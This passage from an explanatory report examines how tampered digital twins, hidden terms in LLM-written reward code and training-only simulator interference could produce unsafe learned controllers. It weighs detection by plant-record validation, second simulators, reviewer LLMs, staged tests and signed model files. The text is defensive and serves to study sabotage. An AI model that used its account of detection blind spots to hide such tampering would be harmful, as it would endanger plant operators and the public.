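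Engineers can limit the LLM's influence further by writing the main reward themselves. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the LLM writes a function that estimates progress toward the goal, and the training program uses it only as potential-based shaping. By the shaping theorem, even a badly wrong progress function leaves the best policy unchanged, though it may slow or mislead training. The LLM also writes code that tells the controller which part of the task it is in. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this code is correct, so the code needs a separate review.

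### A second LLM as reviewer

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) suggests that a second LLM or a formal verifier, a program that checks code against precise rules, could look for safety violations in generated rewards. It also recommends restricting rewards to safe templates, testing them extensively in simulation and requiring human approval for changes in safety-critical systems. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight by several LLMs among the defenses for robots. Neither paper measures how often a reviewing LLM finds a hidden term in a controller's reward code.

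Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt's choices with those of human-written measures and found that adding analyzers improved the agreement, but using more than three made no significant difference. This evidence is indirect, since the analyzers evaluated the policies' behavior and did not check the code for sabotage. In the power-grid study, the LLM sometimes underrated severe violations, which is a reason to keep an expert involved.

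A second reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an engineer misses half of all planted terms and a reviewing LLM misses a fifth. If their mistakes are independent, a tenth get past both. If the engineer also misses every term the LLM misses, a fifth get past both, so the engineer's review adds nothing to the LLM's.

An LLM that reviews reward code is less likely to share the mistakes of the LLM that wrote it if it comes from another developer and is given the engineers' own specification, without the prompt and examples that produced the code. The reviewer also needs the source of every function the reward calls. Besides asking whether the code is safe, the engineers can ask for a list of every condition in it and a test case for each. They can then run the tests themselves and check that the tests reach every line.

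## Can comparison with plant measurements expose a tampered model?

Engineers can check reward code only by reading and testing it, but they can also check a simulator's physics against plant measurements. This comparison, called model validation, can quickly expose a false valve gain if the alteration applies everywhere and the records include enough valve movement. It is much weaker against alterations that apply only in rare states.

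### Replaying the records

For the toy tank, validation takes four steps:

1. The engineer takes a stretch of plant records that gives the level error x, the valve action u and the next level error at every step.
2. For each row, the engineer sets the twin to the recorded x, applies the recorded u and notes the next error that the twin predicts.
3. The engineer subtracts the prediction from the recorded next error, which gives the prediction error.
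4. The engineer tests whether noise alone could plausibly explain the prediction errors.

In the real tank, the next error is x + u plus noise, such as ripples in the inflow. If the twin uses a gain of b, its prediction error is (1 − b)·u plus the noise. With a correct twin, b = 1 and only the noise remains. With b = 0.48, the value at which a trained controller would make the real level swing forever, the prediction error also includes 0.52·u, which rises and falls with the valve.

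Suppose the noise and the valve actions both have a standard deviation of 0.1, which is about how far a well-tuned controller would move the valve to cancel such noise. The false twin's prediction errors then have a standard deviation of 0.113 instead of 0.100. With only 100 rows, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Estimating the gain from the records is a much sharper test. The engineer multiplies each valve action by the change in level that followed, adds up the results and divides by the sum of u². The standard error of this estimate is

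0.1 / √(sum of u²) = 0.1 / √(100 × 0.1²) = 0.1.

The gain estimated from the records is therefore about 1, with a standard error of 0.1. The twin's gain of 0.48 is about five standard errors below that, a gap that would occur by chance less than once in a million tries.

Some engineers instead replay the whole record from a single starting state and compare the simulated curve with the measured one. This is a worse test for the tank because the noise accumulates. After 100 steps, even a correct twin would typically be about 1 unit away from the real level, while the false gain would typically add only about 0.5.

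### Excitation and coverage

The standard error depends on the sum of u², so the valve has to move. Control engineers use "excitation" to mean input variation that makes records informative. If the valve never moved, every value of b would fit the records equally well, and if it moved half as far, the engineer would need four times as many rows for the same precision.

The records also have to cover the states where the twin is wrong. Suppose the twin uses a false gain, b = 0.48, only when the error is below −2.5, and the plant is in that region for one row in 1,000. A record of 10,000 rows then has only ten from that region. The table shows how well different records expose the false gain.

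| Where the twin is wrong | Records used | Standard error of the gain | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 100 ordinary rows | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| Below −2.5 | 10 rows from that region, small valve actions | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| Below −2.5 | All 10,000 rows together | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Below −2.5 | No rows from that region | No estimate | None |
| Below −2.5 | One row from that region, valve action of 2 | 0.05 | 10 |

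A difference of 1.6 standard errors is weak evidence. Even with a perfect twin, about one comparison in ten differs by that much through chance, so an engineer who divided the tank's states into 50 regions would find about five such differences. An engineer who investigated only differences above three standard errors would miss this false gain about nine times in ten. Averaging over all the rows hides it completely, and if the data include no visits to the region, the test has no power.

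One large valve movement in the region where the twin was altered can expose tampering better than years of ordinary operation. If the records include even one recovery from an error of −3 in which the valve opened by 2, the twin's prediction will be off by about 1 unit, ten times the noise. Engineers looking for tampering should therefore start with the plant's unusual days, such as trips, start-ups and supply failures, which they might otherwise discard as unrepresentative.

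Comparing a model with plant records can reveal errors in the model but can't prove it correct. If a prediction error is too large to be noise, the model, the measurements or the assumed noise is wrong. A good fit shows only that the model is accurate near the recorded states and actions. For example, the tank's true equation and a version that halves the gain below −2.5 make identical predictions for every row above −2.5, so adding more of those rows can't distinguish them.

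### Two models, one record

Several models may fit even a thorough record of plant measurements. A parameter is identifiable if only one value fits the data, and feedback from a controller can make parameters unidentifiable.

So far the engineer has assumed that the level stays constant when the valve is closed. Suppose they aren't sure, because a fuller tank might drain faster, and the old controller always set the valve to −0.5·x. In the real tank, the next error is x − 0.5x = 0.5x. If 26% of the error in a twin disappears by itself at each step and the valve gain is 0.48, the twin predicts 0.74x − 0.24x, which is also 0.5x. No amount of data from that controller can distinguish the twin from the real tank, yet a controller trained in the twin would have a gain of about 1.48 and overshoot in the real tank by about half the original error. A few valve movements that don't follow the level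 would reveal the difference. If the valve opens by 1 when the level is on target, the real level rises by 1 and the twin's by 0.48.

An engineer who sees a mismatch between the model and the plant measurements may adjust whichever parameter makes the curves agree, and the tampered parameter may stay in the file.

### The 1996 outage

Power engineers encountered both problems on August 10, 1996, when the grid of western North America broke into four islands and 7.49 million customers lost power. A line had sagged close to a tree, the generators at one large dam had begun to trip, and power had begun to oscillate more and more strongly between north and south.

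Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10,1996 WSCC System Outage*, simulated the outage with the standard planning model, which the region's utilities had assembled from their own data. In the simulation, the oscillations died away and the grid survived. The simulated frequency fell only 60% as far as the recorded frequency, and the steady decline in voltage was missing.

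The researchers then expanded the model to include a detailed representation of a long direct-current line to Los Angeles, the automatic controls that raised output at three dams, and the voltage controls at several others. They removed the speed controls of large steam turbines, which in practice may take minutes to respond, and represented part of the demand as electric motors. The new model reproduced the collapse well. Damping measures how fast oscillations shrink, so a negative value means they grow. Just before the breakup, the recorded damping was −7.62%, and the new model gave −6.35%.

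In a discussion printed with the paper, three engineers from Powertech Labs replied that they had reproduced the growing oscillations without any motor models, by raising the share of demand that draws constant power whatever the voltage. They concluded that retuning stabilizers at three power plants in Southern California would have prevented the collapse, whereas Kosterev and colleagues emphasized voltage support and the electrical distance between north and south. Both models fitted the same event but implied different repairs. Kosterev and colleagues answered that a simulation can produce growing oscillations in several ways, and that a model that fits well under one set of conditions may fail under others. They defended the motor models on physical grounds, because the day was hot and air conditioners and irrigation pumps were running.

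John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory added that a working group had reported nearly all of these modeling faults some years earlier. Engineers had compared the model with measurements and found it wrong, but the faults had stayed in the planning model.

After the blackout, western power plants had to run baseline performance tests and repeat them every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). Repeating the tests matters because models also go out of date. *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) describes how individually insignificant discrepancies in component models add up until the whole model no longer behaves like the grid.

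### What the grid standards require

North America now has two main standards for checking grid models against reality. MOD-026-2 covers models of individual plants and replaces MOD-026-1, on voltage control, and MOD-027-1, on frequency control. MOD-033-3 covers planners' models of whole areas. Both took effect on April 1, 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), but most of MOD-026-2 is not yet binding. Planners must publish their model requirements by April 2027, and plant owners' duties begin in April 2029, according to the compliance consultancy NAES. Ontario has set the same dates.

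The definitions FERC approved with these standards distinguish validation from model verification, which compares the model's structure and parameters with documents describing the equipment and its settings. For the tank, checking the model's valve parameters against the valve's data sheet would be verification.

NERC's *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Models and Data* (2025), a late draft of MOD-026-2, requires a plant owner to validate a model against at least one voltage event and one frequency event, each of which can be a staged test or a natural disturbance. The owner must repeat the validation within ten years, and must send an updated model within 180 days of any change that alters the plant's response. The events can be small. In the eastern grid, a natural frequency deviation of 0.04 hertz is enough, such as a dip from 60 to 59.96 hertz. A model that passes such a test may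 still badly mispredict how the plant responds to a severe disturbance.

Owners also don't have to validate the parts of the model that matter most in rare conditions. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard* (2025) explains that protection functions, which disconnect a plant, and limiters, which cap its output, need verification but not validation. A false protection setting would therefore pass if the settings documents contained the same false value or if the reviewer missed it.

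From April 2027, MOD-026-2 requires a planner to send an owner the model currently in use within 90 days of a written request. The owner can then compare the planner's copy with its own, which can help reveal alterations. The data-sharing rules in MOD-032 don't require anyone to make this comparison.

MOD-033-3 requires planning coordinators to compare the steady-state and dynamic models of their whole areas with the real grid, normally at least once every 24 months. The coordinators set their own tolerances. NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2021-01 System Model Validation with IBRs* (2025) gives examples for steady conditions, such as 2% to 4% for voltage and 10% or 100 megawatts for power flows. For disturbances, it suggests that an engineer could plot the simulated and recorded curves on one graph and judge by eye whether they are similar.

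Tolerances like these suit their purpose of finding models that would mislead a planner. A 10% error in the tank's gain would hardly matter either, because a controller trained on a twin with b = 0.9 has a penalty on the real tank only about 1% above the ideal. But a person comparing curves by eye would probably miss a deviation that lasted a few steps, or one that appeared only in a disturbance nobody had replayed.

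### How often are honest models wrong?

Anyone looking for tampering has to find it among the many ordinary errors in grid models. The most serious documented errors are in models of inverter-based plants (solar farms, wind farms and batteries that connect through power electronics). NERC (2025) analyzed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which such plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 megawatts in total. It named poor modeling and poor study practices as contributing causes.

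NERC also asked owners for the settings in use at their plants and compared these with the owners' own model files and with the interconnection-wide case that planners share. The comparison covered seven settings across 150 plants. The table shows the share of plants where the values matched.

| Setting | Field and owner's model file | Owner's model file and shared case | Field and shared case |
|---|---|---|---|
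| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 70% | 46% |
| Low frequency at which the response starts | 42% | 68% | 35% |
| High frequency at which the response starts | 40% | 70% | 33% |
| Low voltage at which ride-through mode starts | 38% | 69% | 27% |
| High voltage at which ride-through mode starts | 52% | 66% | 37% |

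For six of the seven settings, the shared case matched the values in the field at fewer than half of the plants. Many of the errors were already in the owners' files, and the shared case often differed from those files too.

NERC took the field settings from worksheets and did not inspect the plants. Several owners relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the worksheets, so some mismatches may be worksheet errors. NERC also counted matches without reporting how far apart the other values were, so the table shows how often mismatches occurred but not their effect.

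Measurements from real disturbances suggest that the effect can be serious. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, summarizes NERC's study of a 2022 disturbance near Odessa, Texas. The study covered about 1,700 megawatts of inverter-based plants, and none had a model that reproduced how the plant rode through the event. Both detailed electromagnetic models and simpler ones failed.

Most of the explanations on record are mundane. NERC's *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions IBR Performance and Modeling* (2025) notes that owners were not following its voluntary recommendations and that many did not have basic equipment data at hand. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, reports that developers sometimes submit an idealized model of a plant's main controller for early studies, then choose a supplier and find from the new model that the site can't pass the required tests. Williams, in *Upcoming Changes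 to MOD-026 and MOD-027*, warns that smaller owners in particular rely too heavily on outside modeling companies.

Because ordinary errors are so common, a mismatch is weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose someone has altered 1 in every 1,000 settings, and 60% of the untouched ones are wrong anyway. Only about 1 mismatch in 600 would then be deliberate, and no investigator could follow up every mismatch. If just 1% of the untouched settings were wrong, about 1 mismatch in 11 would be deliberate. Correcting ordinary errors is therefore useful for security, even if it never uncovers an attacker.

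Engineers usually respond to a mismatch by correcting the file, which can destroy evidence of tampering. An engineer who finds b = 0.48 in the tank's twin should fix it, but also keep the old file and find out when the number changed.

These figures come from power grids, where regulators collect and publish them. Few comparable figures are published for process plants. One exception is the Darmstadt heating simulator, whose totals differed from the measured ones by 5% to 6%, so it would have passed a check with a 10% tolerance.

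### Changes that the comparison misses

Validation tests only the code that runs during the replay. Engineers often validate the physics model without the wrappers and scripts that surround it in training. The test would then miss a wrapper that weakens every valve action during training. It would also miss a Daze simulator's interference if that interference is active only during training.

Replaying the records through the complete training environment closes part of this gap. Suppose a Daze version of the tank simulator interferes in 1% of steps, replacing the recorded valve action with a random one between −3 and 3. In 10,000 replayed rows, about 100 would have prediction errors typically 17 times the noise. An engineer would almost certainly notice them if the simulator also interfered during the replay. It might not, because tampered software can be designed to act only in certain runs,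 as fast16 was.

An attacker could also alter parts of the training setup outside the physics, such as the reward code, the discount factor, the range for domain randomization or the choice of starting states. These changes don't affect the twin's prediction for a given state and action.

The measurements can also be false. If the tank's valve sensor reports twice the true movement, the records will give a gain of 0.5, so a twin with b = 0.5 will pass validation and a correct twin will fail. A program that re-estimates b from these records every night would make the twin wrong without anyone editing its file. The false records could come from a badly calibrated sensor or from a person who altered them to match an altered twin, though that person would need access to both the records and the twin.

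The comparison is less reliable when the "measurements" come partly from the model being tested. Grid operators often use a state estimator, a program that combines noisy readings with a grid model to calculate the most likely voltages and flows. NERC warns in its rationale for MOD-033-3 that an estimate based on the model under test can make that model look better than it is. Using raw readings avoids this problem. For the tank, an engineer could also install a separate flow meter and check that the water entering, minus the water leaving, matches the change in level.

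### Staged tests

If the records contain no visits to a rare state, engineers can take the plant there on purpose. In the tank, they could drain the water until the error was −3, open the valve by 1 and measure the result. With a noise of 0.1, that one measurement would give the gain there as precisely as 100 ordinary rows.

The disruption a test causes depends on the plant. Draining the tank interrupts the supply to whatever it feeds and may run a pump dry. In a chemical plant, a similar test could spoil a batch or trigger a shutdown. The number of possible tests also grows quickly with the number of measurements. If a plant has six important measurements and engineers divide each into five ranges, there are 15,625 combinations. They can test only a few, so it makes sense to choose states where a wrong control action would do the most harm.

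Changes elsewhere in the system can also make a test result obsolete within hours. On the morning of the 1996 outage, the western grid's response to a dynamic brake (a large resistor that briefly absorbs power) had a healthy damping of 8.4%. According to measurements Hauer published in the discussion, damping was down to 3.7% after a line failed that afternoon and negative an hour later.

NERC considers it infeasible to test whole inverter-based plants by staging severe grid disturbances. Small tests are not a substitute because they never activate some of the limits, protection and control modes that a severe disturbance does. Natural disturbances may not occur when needed, or at all. Under MOD-026-2, the manufacturer therefore tests a single inverter, usually in a factory, and compares its response with a detailed electromagnetic model. The owner combines such models into a model of the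 whole plant and uses it to check the simpler model that planners need.

The factory test provides real measurements of extreme conditions without endangering the grid. But for the plant as a whole, the check on severe disturbances compares one model with another, so it would miss an alteration present in both. If the owner can't get factory results, they only have to document the reason.

Engineers don't have to stage natural disturbances, but they need suitable recorders in place beforehand. They can then use the recordings to find faults in a model that ordinary data would never reveal. AEMO's *Validation of dynamic models for distributed PV and composite load* (2025) used three recent events to test models of electricity demand and rooftop solar panels. Some of this equipment disconnects itself during deep voltage dips. The newer models reproduced that behavior reasonably well, but the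 traditional demand model could not reproduce it at all.

Process plants have similar opportunities during commissioning and before planned shutdowns, when the equipment passes through unusual states anyway. A few extra valve movements at those times are cheaper than a special test. The best time to check the tank's gain below −2.5 would be when the owner next has to empty it for cleaning.

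## What is lost when one digital twin both trains and certifies a controller?

A false value in a digital twin can survive a comparison with plant records, especially if it applies only in rare states. If engineers train a controller in that twin and then use the same twin to decide whether the controller is ready for the plant, training fits the controller to the false value and the test counts that fit as good performance. This is a common-mode failure, because one altered number defeats both the training and the test meant to catch bad training.

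The controller from the toy tank's twin with b = 0.48 has a gain of 2.00, which makes the real level swing forever. The table compares it with a sound controller, whose gain is 0.99, on a hypothetical acceptance test that starts the level 2 units too high and requires an error below 0.1 after three steps.

| Controller | Error after three steps in the false twin | Error after three steps in the real tank | Total penalty in the false twin | Total penalty in the real tank |
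|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2.00, trained in the false twin | 0.0001 | −2.00 | 4.17 | Grows without limit |
| k = 0.99, trained in a correct twin | 0.29 | Almost 0 | 5.57 | 4.04 |

The false twin passes the dangerous controller and fails the sound one. Training minimizes the penalty in the twin, so if it succeeds, no other controller can score better there.

Engineers usually test with new random seeds and new starting levels. These tests can show that a controller has learned only a few episodes, but they all still use b = 0.48. A Daze simulator is no better for testing the controllers trained in it, because it cancels the attacker's target action whenever it shows the trigger.

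### What a passed test is worth

Suppose the engineers believe there is a 1% chance that someone has tampered with the twin and made the controller unsafe. Let q be the chance that such a controller passes a test, and assume that sound controllers always pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance of tampering after a pass is

0.01·q / (0.01·q + 0.99).

If the tampered twin always passes its own controller, q is 1 and the result is 1%, the same as before the test. A thousand passes also leave it at 1%, because the controller would pass every time whether or not the twin had been tampered with. A second simulator that exposes the fault with probability 0.6 has a q of 0.4, so a pass there lowers the 1% to about 0.4%.

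| Tests the controller has passed | q | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Any number in the training twin | 1 | 1% |
| One second simulator | 0.4 | 0.40% |
| A second simulator that has an even chance of containing the same altered value | 0.7 | 0.70% |
| A second and a third simulator with unrelated blind spots | 0.16 | 0.16% |
| A second and a third simulator with the same blind spots | 0.4 | 0.40% |

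The assumption that sound controllers always pass is optimistic, because simulators of the same plant often disagree for reasons other than tampering. If the second simulator wrongly fails 10% of sound controllers, a pass still lowers the suspicion to about 0.45%, but a failure raises it to only about 6%. The engineers would therefore have to find out why the simulators disagree before accusing anyone.

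### What two simulators can share

The figure of 0.6 depends on how much the second simulator has in common with the first. Two simulators of the tank may come from different vendors and still read b from the same parameter file, use the same library of valve models, or have been set up by the same engineer. They may also run on the same network, where malware such as fast16 could spread from one to the other. If engineers calibrated both on records from the same faulty valve sensor, both will contain the same false gain, and their agreement will wrongly appear to confirm it.

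The best-known test of whether separate teams make different mistakes comes from ordinary programming. In N-version programming, several people write the same program independently, and the system uses the majority's output. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

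Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 127 their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. The programmers worked at two universities, but every shared fault in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both.

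Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had followed a casual development process with too little testing. They added that a UCLA experiment with stricter rules had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted identical faults without testing whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. A NASA study of 20 programs, which used a method close to UCLA's, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

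The same reply contains evidence in favor of using several versions. The average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for three programs that voted, an improvement of about 17 times. If failures had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.000001, a far larger improvement. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

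Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other programs. The programs they tested had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. The faults were also accidental. People make the same mistakes because they find the same parts of a problem hard. In a simulator, those parts are probably the rare states with few measurements. A saboteur's change appears in two simulators only if the saboteur can access both, or something they share. A simulator from another team therefore protects better against a tampered file than against a common misunderstanding of the plant, as long as that team doesn't copy the file.

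Cost used to be the main argument against writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that LLMs have made programs much cheaper to write and that people have begun experimenting with many implementations of one specification. An LLM could write a second tank simulator in minutes. But if the same LLM wrote the first one, or if both simulators rely on the same altered data sheet, they may well share an error.

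### Testing a driving controller on two simulators

*Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a second simulator helps in testing neural networks that keep a car in its lane. The team used two general-purpose driving simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, which they call digital siblings. An automatic search generated 10,260 test roads, and the team also ran the roads found for each simulator on the other. They compared the results with those from a digital twin of a one-sixteenth-scale electric car.

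Multiplying the failure rates in the two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, gave a combined prediction for each type of road. For a network called Dave-2, the correlation between this prediction and the failure rate in the twin was 0.710, compared with 0.650 for BeamNG alone and 0.583 for Udacity alone. Across three networks and two kinds of camera image, the combined prediction had the highest correlation in four of the six cases. For predictions of failure based on how far the car strayed from the middle of the lane, BeamNG alone usually did slightly better than the two combined.

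These gains are modest, and the study doesn't address the question a plant operator would ask about tampering. The twin used as ground truth was itself a simulator. The team also trained the networks on images from all three simulators, so the results don't show how a controller trained in only one simulator behaves in another.

The team multiplied the two simulators' failure rates, which would also hide tampering. The product is high only if both simulators show failures. This suits engineers who want to avoid false alarms. On one group of roads, Dave-2 failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG, and the combined prediction of no failure matched the twin. For the tank, the controller with k = 2.00 would have a failure rate of 0 in the false twin and 1 in a correct simulator. The product is 0, so the method would report no problem.

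To find tampering, engineers should investigate any test on which the simulators disagree. This produces more false alarms than investigating only the failures that both simulators report. If each simulator wrongly reports a failure in 10% of tests, independently of the other, both will do so in 1% of tests and at least one will in 19%. Disagreement may be common in practice. Biagiola and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, that found inconsistent safety violations in the same scenarios.

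### What assurance rules require

Several standards and regulations specify when engineers may use a simulator's results as evidence, but none appears to require different simulators for training and approval.

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has a recommended practice for digital twins, DNV-RP-A204. It covers a twin from concept to operation, including the twin's quality and the maturity of the organizations that build and maintain it (DNV, 2023). DNV's *Taking digital twins from hype to real value* says the requirements depend on how critical the application is. A twin that approves controllers would presumably face stricter requirements than one that only displays trends, but this description doesn't mention whether the same twin may also train those controllers.

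IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic safety systems. It would apply to an electronic version of the tank's float switch, and to the learned controller only if the plant relied on that controller for safety. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a presentation for the testing company UL Solutions, explains how the standard classifies the software tools that developers use:

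- T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the safety system's code or data.
- T2 tools test the design or code. They can miss a defect but can't create one.
- T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the code or data, so they can introduce a defect.

By these definitions, a twin that tests a controller is probably a T2 tool, and a twin that trains one is probably T3, because it helps determine the neural network's weights. A twin that does both can introduce a defect and then fail to detect it. The standard requires evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification, and developers must qualify each new version of a tool. But EL-Sayed criticizes the current edition for not requiring a risk analysis of tool errors. The standard requires no qualification for T1 tools, which can include modeling tools that generate no code. An engineer who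 used the tank's twin only to choose the height of a mechanical float switch might therefore not have to qualify the twin.

A third edition is close to completion. Its draft software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has a new mandatory annex on confidence in such tools. According to EL-Sayed, the evidence a developer needs depends partly on how well other checks would catch the tool's errors. For a tool that can introduce errors into the most critical functions, the required level of confidence is 1 if checks on the tool's own input and output catch the errors, 3 if checks on data derived from them do, and 4 if neither kind of check is in place. Developers therefore have a reason to add a separate check, but they don't have to use a second simulator. A test in the same false twin shouldn't count as such a check,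 because it wouldn't catch the error.

IEC 61508 is mainly about accidents. IEC (2026) states that the series sets no requirements on malicious action apart from the analysis of hazards and risks, and refers readers to separate security standards.

The rules for automated vehicles cover simulation in the most detail. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, allows manufacturers to use simulation for approval but forbids approval based on simulation alone. The approval authority must carry out or watch a set of physical tests, such as lane keeping and avoiding a pedestrian, and it chooses the combinations of speeds, targets and other test conditions.

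The regulation also has a part on the credibility of virtual testing, which requires manufacturers to store every version of the simulation software that produced data for certification, trace results to the version that produced them, and document the data they used to validate the models. Manufacturers must also explain why they trust any outside models they rely on. These records would help an investigator reconstruct what happened, but a manufacturer could still use the same well-documented simulator for both training and testing. A March 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added rules for automated parking and left the part on credibility unchanged.

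UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, has similar guidance and comes closest to recommending a second simulator. Manufacturers should estimate the uncertainty from their modeling assumptions, for example by comparing different modeling approaches "whenever possible". The assessor should audit the manufacturer's documents and may test the complete simulation tool.

UN News (2026) reports that draft worldwide rules for automated driving require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of one paragraph of the rules, would let assessors do confirmatory testing virtually too, within the limits of the simulation tool. If they used the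 manufacturer's own tool, and the manufacturer had also trained the system in it, the confirmatory tests would have the same simulation errors as the training.

### Hardware in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers run the final software on the final control hardware and connect it to a simulated plant. For the tank, they would run the learned controller on the plant's real control computer and feed it simulated water levels. The test can reveal a slow computer, a reversed signal or a unit error between the software and the hardware. But if the training twin supplies the simulated levels, b is still 0.48 and the controller passes. That result depends on the twin, although the real equipment makes it look independent.

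Adding the real valve to the bench helps if engineers measure the flow through it, because they can then calculate the true b for the tank. If they measure only the valve's position, the twin still converts position into flow.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the controller computes actions from live measurements while the existing controller or an operator runs the plant, and engineers compare the two sets of actions. When the real level is 0.1 too high, the controller trained on the false twin outputs a valve action of −0.20, about twice what a sound controller would output.

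The engineers can't see what an action of −0.20 would have done, because the valve never carries it out. The twin predicts a good result. Instead of relying on the twin's false value, they can estimate the plant's gain from its records, which gives 1, and combine it with the gain of 2 they observe in the controller. Each step would then multiply the error by 1 − 2 = −1, so the level would never settle.

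A neural network's gain usually varies with the state, so the calculation would be harder for a real controller and would cover only the states that occurred. Judging by appearance is also unreliable, as the operators at ENEOS Materials found.

Shadow operation requires mostly time, but a few months of it provide little evidence about rare failures. EL-Sayed calculates that justifying software by past use at the lowest of the standard's four safety levels takes about 3 million hours without a failure, for 95% confidence. One plant would need more than 340 years to accumulate those hours. A fault that appears once in a million hours has only a 0.4% chance of appearing in six months (about 4,400 hours).

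### Staged commissioning

Staged commissioning gives the controller real control in small steps. The tank's engineers might first limit the valve to actions between −0.2 and 0.2. If the level starts 0.1 too high, the controller trained on the false twin keeps swinging it between 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low. A sound controller brings it to within about 0.001 of the target, apart from noise. The engineers would see the difference within minutes, and the risk would be low because the limits keep each movement small.

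This test uses the real tank's physics, but the pass mark may still come from the twin. If the twin also exaggerates the normal ripples in the level, the engineers might accept the swing as ordinary. They can avoid this by taking the pass mark from the old controller's records.

Rare states remain a problem because narrow limits and close supervision keep the plant away from the conditions in which a hidden behavior might appear. Suppose the behavior needs a failed water supply, which happens on average once in three years. Six months of operation would have about a 15% chance of including such a failure. Even if the engineers always recognized the bad response, six months without seeing one would lower a 1% suspicion only to about 0.85%. A second simulator can produce a failed water supply on demand, so the earlier figure of 0.4% is plausible for it, provided the simulator's behavior in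 that state comes from a separate source.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it may still share with the training twin | False b everywhere | False b only in a rare state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second simulator | Building, validating and maintaining another model | Parameters, libraries, staff, network, calibration data | Finds it if b comes from a separate source | Can find it, if someone has separate data for that state |
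| Hardware in the loop | Test bench and control hardware | The whole plant model, unless the bench uses another one | Misses it if the bench uses the same twin | Misses it if the bench uses the same twin |
| Shadow operation | Months of staff time | Any predictions that engineers take from the twin | Finds it if engineers also use plant records | Usually misses it |
| Staged commissioning | Staff time and some risk to production | Pass marks and limits set with the twin | Finds it quickly | Usually misses it |

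The second simulator can be the most expensive of these. Biagiola and colleagues report that a detailed digital twin of a vehicle can take up to five years to develop. A much simpler model may be enough to check a controller. Someone who has not seen the twin could write a few equations for the flows into and out of the tank, taking b from the valve maker's data sheet, and these would expose a controller with k = 2.00. Such a model would be too crude to train a good controller for a complicated plant. It would also disagree with the twin on small details, so engineers would have to decide in advance how large a disagreement is worth investigating.

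## How can the integrity of a simulator be checked before and during training?

Testing a controller in a second simulator can show that it is unsafe, but not which file someone altered in the first simulator, or when. To find that out, engineers have to check the first simulator, along with its wrappers and settings. They can do most of this before training, but one check has to run during training because altered software may behave properly in every other kind of run.

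### Hashes, signatures and change records

*Secure Exchange of Black-Box Simulation Models using Functional Mockup Interface* (Wolf, Schleipen and Frey, 2023) reports that companies usually exchange FMUs by email or as downloads from the vendor's website. An encrypted connection protects the file only in transit, so anyone who can write to the web server can replace both the file and any hash published there.

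A digital signature solves this problem. The vendor signs the hash with a private key, and customers verify the signature with the matching public key. A certificate from an authority the customers trust links the public key to the vendor. An intruder without the private key could still change the tank's b from 1 to 0.48, but couldn't produce a valid signature for the changed file.

The signature proves that the file hasn't changed since someone with the vendor's key signed it. It is valid even if b was already 0.48 by then. Wolf and colleagues assume that both companies are trustworthy and treat the internet between them as the main danger. They suggest giving employees personal certificates, which wouldn't stop a dishonest employee but would let investigators see whose key signed the file. *Towards Secure Digital Twins* (Kulik, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) recommends loading only models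 that their authors have signed, and adds that signing alone doesn't protect against insiders.

FMI has no signatures of its own, so Wolf and colleagues propose three places to put them:

- Inside the FMU. The hash of an archive can't go inside that archive, because adding it would change the hash. The vendor therefore lists a separate hash for each file and signs the list. The importing tool should warn about any file that isn't on it.
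- On the vendor's website. The vendor can then renew certificates easily, but a computer without internet access can't fetch them, and the models may stop working if the vendor goes bankrupt.
- In a container around the FMU, written in AutomationML, a format for describing industrial equipment. This works offline and suits other model formats too.

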